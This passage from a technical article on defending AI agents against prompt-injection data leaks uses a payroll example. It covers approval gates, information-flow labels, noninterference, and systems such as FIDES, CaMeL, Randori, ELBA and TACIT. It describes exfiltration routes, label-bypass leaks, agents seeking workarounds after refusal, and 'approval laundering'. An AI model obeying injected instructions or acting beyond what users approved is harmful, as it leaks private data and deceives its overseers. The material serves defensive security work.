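2. Close the network, end any connections that are still open and test from outside that nothing gets through.
3. Load the payroll and run the generated code.
4. Pass the result to the gate and delete the sandbox.

Vercel's example downloads the data while the network is still on. That is safe for public data, but if a payroll is already in the sandbox, an installation script could read it and send it out. Tuttle also suggests briefly opening a connection at the end to upload the result. Hostile code may still be running in the background then, with the payroll in memory, and could send it out. It is safer for the gate to collect the file from outside the sandbox and upload it.

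### What a person needs to see before approving

When the gate holds an output, someone has to decide what to do with it, but approval prompts often show too little to make that decision well. CellShock's prompt, for example, left out the formula. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging users' files, and failures in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the software approved the action automatically, sometimes because users had turned the prompts off. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits everything in the script.

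The information may also lie outside the request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes this point about agents generally, and the two sales totals are a good example. A reviewer who sees only Tuesday's table has no reason to refuse it. She needs to see:

- the rebuilt output in full, exactly as the recipient will get it
- who will receive it, and whether they can pass it on
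- which private data the code could read
- earlier releases from the same data
- anything the scanner flagged

The gate must then release exactly the file she approved. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites research on "approval laundering", in which a system carries out a different action from the one the user approved. Storing a fingerprint of the approved file can prevent this, as it can for an editor's trusted settings.

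Asking a reviewer to approve more outputs can make approval less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who pays less attention with every request and finds that a system that asks about everything can do worse than one that asks selectively. This result comes from a model rather than a study of people. For example, suppose 100 outputs a day include ten leaks. A reviewer who looks at all 100 gets tired and catches 40% of the leaks, which is four. If a scanner instead sends her the ten most suspicious outputs, eight of which are leaks, and she catches 90% of those, she stops about seven.

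*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on research with software developers, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver, so a product shouldn't treat them as a sign of trust and ask less carefully next time. It also notes that agents look for workarounds after a refusal. Rejected outputs should therefore count towards any limit on attempts, and the explanation returned to the model should be short.

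*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a finding that current systems often make users choose between repeated prompts and an automatic reviewer whose reasons they can't see. Systems can reduce the prompts by asking only when something crosses the sandbox's boundary. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds this arrangement in Codex and other products. An output gate suits this arrangement because the code can run freely inside the sandbox and the reviewer sees only finished results.

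*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers, recommends allowing low-risk actions, asking about risky ones and forbidding some altogether. It also suggests making mistakes reversible, so that developers needn't catch every problem in advance. A developer can restore a damaged file from a copy, but nobody can undo a leak once the supplier has seen what Jones earns. The gate could therefore release the analyst's own chart to her without a prompt, hold anything addressed to the supplier for approval, and refuse to send individual salaries outside the company even if someone approves it.

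## Tracking private data through the whole system

An output gate checks a result only once, when it leaves the sandbox. Suppose the gate correctly releases the twelve staff-cost totals to the analyst, and the model reads them to describe the chart. Later in the same chat, she asks the assistant to email the supplier about a late delivery. The totals are still in the model's context, along with the instructions hidden in the supplier's file. If the model follows those instructions and adds the totals to the email, the supplier receives them without another check, because no new result has left the sandbox.

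The gate could prevent this only if everyone who might ever receive the totals were known in advance. Information-flow control attaches the restriction to the data instead, so it still applies when a later tool uses the totals. Shmatikov contrasts this with ordinary access control, which restricts who may open a file but not what happens to its contents afterwards.

### Labels for secrecy and trust

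Every piece of data carries a secrecy label, which lists the people who may read it, and a trust label, which records whether an outsider could have written or altered it. Anything that a program or model derives from several inputs inherits the strictest combination of their labels. For secrecy, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use an intersection:

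readers(x combined with y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Suppose Ann and Bob may read one file, and Bob and Carol may read another. Only Bob may read a table that draws on both, and the table is trusted only if both files are trusted.

Whenever the model asks to use a tool, the system checks the labels against two rules. The system may send data only if every recipient is on that data's list of readers. It may take a consequential action, such as making a payment, only if the request and everything in it come from trusted data. Costa and colleagues point out that the first rule alone doesn't stop an injection from choosing the action, but it limits what a hijacked model can disclose.

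These rules would stop the analyst from sending the chart to her auditor, so a system also needs declassification, in which an authorised person adds a reader to the label. In Myers and Liskov's 1997 scheme, each owner of the data can relax only their own part of its label. The analyst could then release payroll figures, but neither the model nor the supplier could.

### The payroll run with labels

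The labels in the payroll run would look like this:

| Data | Who may read it | Trusted? |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst's request | Anyone | Yes |
| The payroll file | The analyst | Yes |
| The supplier's CSV file | The analyst and the supplier | No |
| A program the model writes after reading the CSV file | The analyst and the supplier | No |
| The chart, and anything else the program prints or saves | The analyst | No |

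1. The harness labels the two files when the analyst uploads them.
2. The model reads the first rows of the supplier's file. Its context is now untrusted, and so is the program it writes next.
3. The program reads both files. The harness can't tell which data went into the chart, so the chart inherits "private" from the payroll and "untrusted" from the CSV file. Printed text, error messages and files left in the container get the same labels.
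4. The application shows the chart to the analyst, because she is on its list of readers and displaying a picture has no outside effect.
5. The model asks to fetch a web address that contains figures from the chart. Whoever runs the server would receive the address and isn't on the list, so the system refuses. It has to make the same check before it displays an image from another server.

Labels have a big advantage over scanners here because they depend on where data came from, not what it looks like. Even if hostile code disguises the salaries, the result still carries the payroll's label. But the harness needs a complete list of what the program could read. A harness that relied on labels would have released the confidential definitions in Google's 2024 sandbox as public data, because nobody knew they were there.

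Labels also stop working once data leaves the system. Excel doesn't check them when the analyst opens a downloaded workbook, so the harness still has to remove harmful formulas.

### What noninterference requires

The strongest version of the secrecy rule is noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer defined in 1982. Changing the secret must not change what an outsider sees. Let view(d) be everything the outsider can observe when the system runs on data d. For any two sets of data d₁ and d₂ that differ only in their private parts, the system must satisfy:

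view(d₁) = view(d₂)

If the payroll session runs twice, once with Jones earning 48,200 and once with Jones earning 60,000, the supplier must receive the same emails and web requests in the same order both times. A language model's answers vary at random, so for an agent, each possible sequence of emails and requests must instead be as likely in one run as in the other.

Noninterference covers two kinds of flow. An explicit flow occurs when the model copies a salary into an email, and the label on the email's text will reveal it. An implicit flow occurs when the model sends an empty email only if Jones earns more than 50,000. The email contains nothing private, but by receiving it the supplier learns something about the salary. To catch this, the system must also label the decision to send the email.

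### Willison's three-part rule

A simpler rule, which needs no labels, is to avoid building any AI system with the lethal trifecta of private data, untrusted content and outside communication. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, a page that collects his writing on the subject, warns against this combination. He argues that the only reliable defence is to remove one of the three, and that communication is usually the easiest to restrict. This in effect treats a whole session as one piece of data, so once the session contains both the payroll and the supplier's file, nothing may leave it.

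Cutting off a sandbox's network removes only the sandbox's own connections, not all outside communication. In the payroll run, data can still leave through the model's email tool or the analyst's browser or Excel, and the next program in the container may have tools that this one lacked. The combination is broken only if every recipient of the output, and everyone they pass it to, either cannot reach an outsider or enforces the same restriction. This is Lampson's transitivity rule applied to recipients. A single gap is enough to leak the data. In EchoLeak, the gap was an approved Microsoft server that forwarded it.

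OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, restricts communication across the whole product. It limits outbound requests with fixed rules that a prompt injection can't make the model relax, though an injection can still make an answer wrong. OpenAI's head of security said the mode reduces what ChatGPT can do and isn't meant for everyone. Willison concludes that ChatGPT's default settings don't reliably stop a determined attacker.

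Anthropic's recent results are the best argument against the rule. In August 2026, the company made "auto mode" the default for most Claude Code plans. This mode screens an agent's actions instead of asking the user to approve them. In tests that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded, and an employee suggested calling this "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison wants more independent confirmation, and his doubts seem justified. The 720 attempts covered only 72 scenarios, and he describes a malicious package, presented as a routine step before running tests, that he thinks auto mode might not catch.

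### FIDES and CaMeL

Many useful tasks need all three of Willison's ingredients. FIDES and CaMeL, both from 2025, allow the combination but restrict where each value can go.

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans the work. When a tool returns such text, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the name to another tool, which receives the contents with their labels. The model can also query a second, "quarantined" model, which has no tools, about the contents. FIDES can restrict the answer to a fixed form, such as yes or no, and stores it in another variable.

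FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which means that none of the agent's steps copy private data to a place outsiders can see. This assumes that the user, the models and the tool descriptions are trustworthy, and that attackers can't see what the models receive. The choice of steps can still depend on private data, so someone who sees the order of the tool calls may learn a little. The guarantee also doesn't cover timing or the size of network packets. Costa and colleagues thought full noninterference would be too restrictive, because it would essentially forbid any publicly visible action once the agent might have read something private.

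The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 office, travel, banking and Slack tasks and 36 injected goals. Using GPT-4o, now an old model, an ordinary agent completed 84% of tasks on average across the four settings. FIDES completed 61% without enforcing its rules and 50% when it enforced them. Successful attacks fell from 152 for the ordinary agent to none. But the researchers marked a data field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so the test shows that the rules work with the right labels but doesn't show whether an operator would choose them. FIDES also makes extra calls to the quarantined model, which take time and use tokens.

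CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, has the model plan the whole task before any untrusted data arrives. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, a privileged model receives only the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the plan and calls a quarantined model to extract information from untrusted text. Each value carries a record of its sources and permitted readers, and a policy uses this record to allow or deny each tool call. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), CaMeL, like FIDES, assumes that the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy.

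For the payroll, the plan would be to read the two files, draw the chart and show it to the analyst. An instruction in the CSV file could not add an email to this plan. But Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) point out in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* that planning ahead fixes only the possible actions and their order. Hostile content can still change a value inside an action, such as the recipient of an email already in the plan, so CaMeL also needs labels.

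Labels work best when each tool has a clear purpose. Foerster's team adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by clicking on the screen, where the same click might open a file or send one. Their version kept up to 57% of leading models' performance. But it had no label rules, and a fake cookie notice could steer it to a hostile website.

### Leaks past CaMeL's labels

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found two ways for private data to get past CaMeL's labels. One relies on an instruction that the program skips. Suppose a program starts with two public values, A and B, which are both "yes", and then follows these instructions:

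1. If Jones earns more than 40,000, change A to "no".
2. If A is "yes", change B to "no".
3. If B is "yes", send the supplier an empty email.

Jones earns 48,200, so A becomes "no", and CaMeL marks it as private because a salary determined the change. With A set to "no", the program skips the next instruction, so B stays "yes" and keeps its public label. The email then goes out. If Jones earned less than 40,000, B would become "no" and the supplier would receive nothing. The supplier can therefore tell whether the salary is above or below 40,000, even though CaMeL labels the decision to send the email as public.

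The other leak comes from retries. When the policy blocks a program, software outside CaMeL's label tracking lets the model try again. Whether a block occurs can depend on a secret, so repeated attempts can reveal Jones's salary one bit at a time. CaMeL censors the error messages it passes back, but this doesn't guarantee that nothing leaks. An attacker would still have to influence the program, which is hard because the planning model doesn't read the supplier's file.

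Garby's team then designed a small programming language, LLMbda, that labels every value, including code the model writes during a run. They used proof-checking software to confirm that LLMbda satisfies noninterference, except for what an outsider can learn from whether a run finishes. Their agent, Randori, first tests its program on artificial data and uses the real account only once the program works, so failed attempts reveal nothing about the real data.

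### Tracking data inside generated code

FIDES does not track data inside a tool, so everything a code interpreter outputs has to carry the labels of everything the code could read. Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) note in *Language-Based Agent Control* that an ordinary sandbox can control files and connections but struggles to enforce a rule such as "data from customer A should never be sent to customer B".

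Their system, ELBA, requires the model to write in Haskell, where a program's type (a description the compiler checks before the program runs) also shows what outside effects the program can have. The developer specifies the type, and the compiler rejects any program that doesn't match it. Any agent the program starts gets the same limits or stricter ones. *LACUNA* (2026) also uses a compiler to restrict which tools generated code can use and what data it can carry out.

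TACIT, which Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, does this in Scala. It puts the contents of private files in a wrapper called "Classified". Code can calculate with the contents only through functions that have no side effects, and the result stays wrapped. When a program prints a wrapped value, the analyst sees it on her screen but the model receives only asterisks. In the payroll run, the model could therefore write a program that adds up the salaries without seeing any of them. A separate trusted model could write a summary if one were needed, and that would also stay wrapped.

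This protects the payroll even if the main model is working for the attacker, an assumption that FIDES doesn't make. The user still has to trust the compiler, TACIT's own library and the separate model. TACIT leaves timing and termination channels open, and its guarantee doesn't cover outside programs that the Scala code starts. If the analyst's chart needed a Python library, for example, TACIT could only decide whether to let it run. She would then have to run the library in an ordinary sandbox and label all its output as private.

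The table gives the main test results. The figures for CaMeL and ELBA come from Garby and colleagues, who reran CaMeL and call ELBA "TypeGuard".

| System and model | Test | Tasks completed without the rules | Tasks completed with the rules | Successful attacks with the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES, GPT-4o | AgentDojo, all four settings | 61% | 50% | None |
| CaMeL, GPT-5.2 | AgentDojo, banking | 67% | 37.5% | None in 231 completed runs |
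| ELBA | AgentDojo, Slack | 71% | 38% | None in 105 |
| Randori, GPT-5.2 | AgentDojo, banking | Not tested | 75% | 2 in 432 |
| TACIT, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Its designers' own leak tests | 83% | 99% | None in 131 |
| TACIT, MiniMax M2.5 | Its designers' own leak tests | 88% | 90% | None in 131 |

Randori appears to complete twice as many tasks as CaMeL, but the comparison is weak. The banking test has only 16 tasks, repeated three times, and Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies. About two-thirds of the banking attacks needed a tool that the user's task would never call for, so planning ahead would usually defeat them without any labels.

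Claude may have scored higher with TACIT's rules only because, without them, it often ran out of time or stopped to warn the user. The results on customer-service tasks are more convincing, with three models scoring 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher using TACIT than using ordinary tool calls. On programming tasks, the one model tested fell from 43.3% to 41.7% with TACIT. Compiling a program took less than a second, and at most 8% of programs needed another attempt.

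### When labels spread to everything

The main objection to information-flow control is that labels only get stricter. Once the analyst's assistant has read one supplier file and one payroll, almost everything it writes is labeled both untrusted and private. Costa and colleagues measured this problem by giving an ordinary agent a single label for its whole conversation. Its completion rate fell from 98.8% to 37.5% on banking tasks and from 93.3% to 20% on Slack tasks. Travel tasks didn't suffer, because the rules allowed many travel tools to use untrusted data.

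FIDES uses finer labels, applied to individual fields, and keeps untrusted fields in variables. This raised the completion rate to 52.5% for banking and 47.6% for Slack. But a model's answer normally has to inherit the labels of everything in its context, since nobody can see which parts the model used. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) describes a method that runs the model with and without a particular input to see whether the answer changes. This can justify a looser label, but the repeated runs take a lot of compute. In *Ghost in the Agent*, Wen (2026) looks for influence through paraphrase, decisions and stored memories, but only in records of finished runs, so the method could help a company investigate a leak but not stop one.

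Running subtasks in separate conversations can keep labels from spreading. The assistant could write the email about the late delivery in a new conversation that contains only the analyst's request. Because that conversation doesn't include the payroll or supplier file, the email stays public and trusted, so the assistant can send it. This works only if the subtasks don't need each other's data, which rules out a chart that compares salaries with supplier prices.

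Approved release covers everything else. Suppose the analyst wants to send the monthly totals to her auditor. She could add the auditor to the label, but untrusted code calculated the totals and may have altered them. Release is safe only if an attacker can't influence what she releases or the decision to release it, a property called robust declassification. She should therefore approve only totals that the harness has recalculated.

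FIDES can also release very short answers, because a yes or no carries only one bit. The designers didn't use this option in their tests. An operator who uses it should limit the number of answers.

Randori lets the model mark specific untrusted data as safe to act on, but only before it has read any of that data. When Garby's team removed this option, one model completed 30 of 48 runs instead of 36, and another 26 instead of 31. The option also made both successful attacks on Randori possible. The user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. When the user has told the agent to obey the file, the system can't use labels to tell a genuine payment request from a false one. It can refuse the task or, as Zhou's team suggests for such cases, ask the user to confirm.
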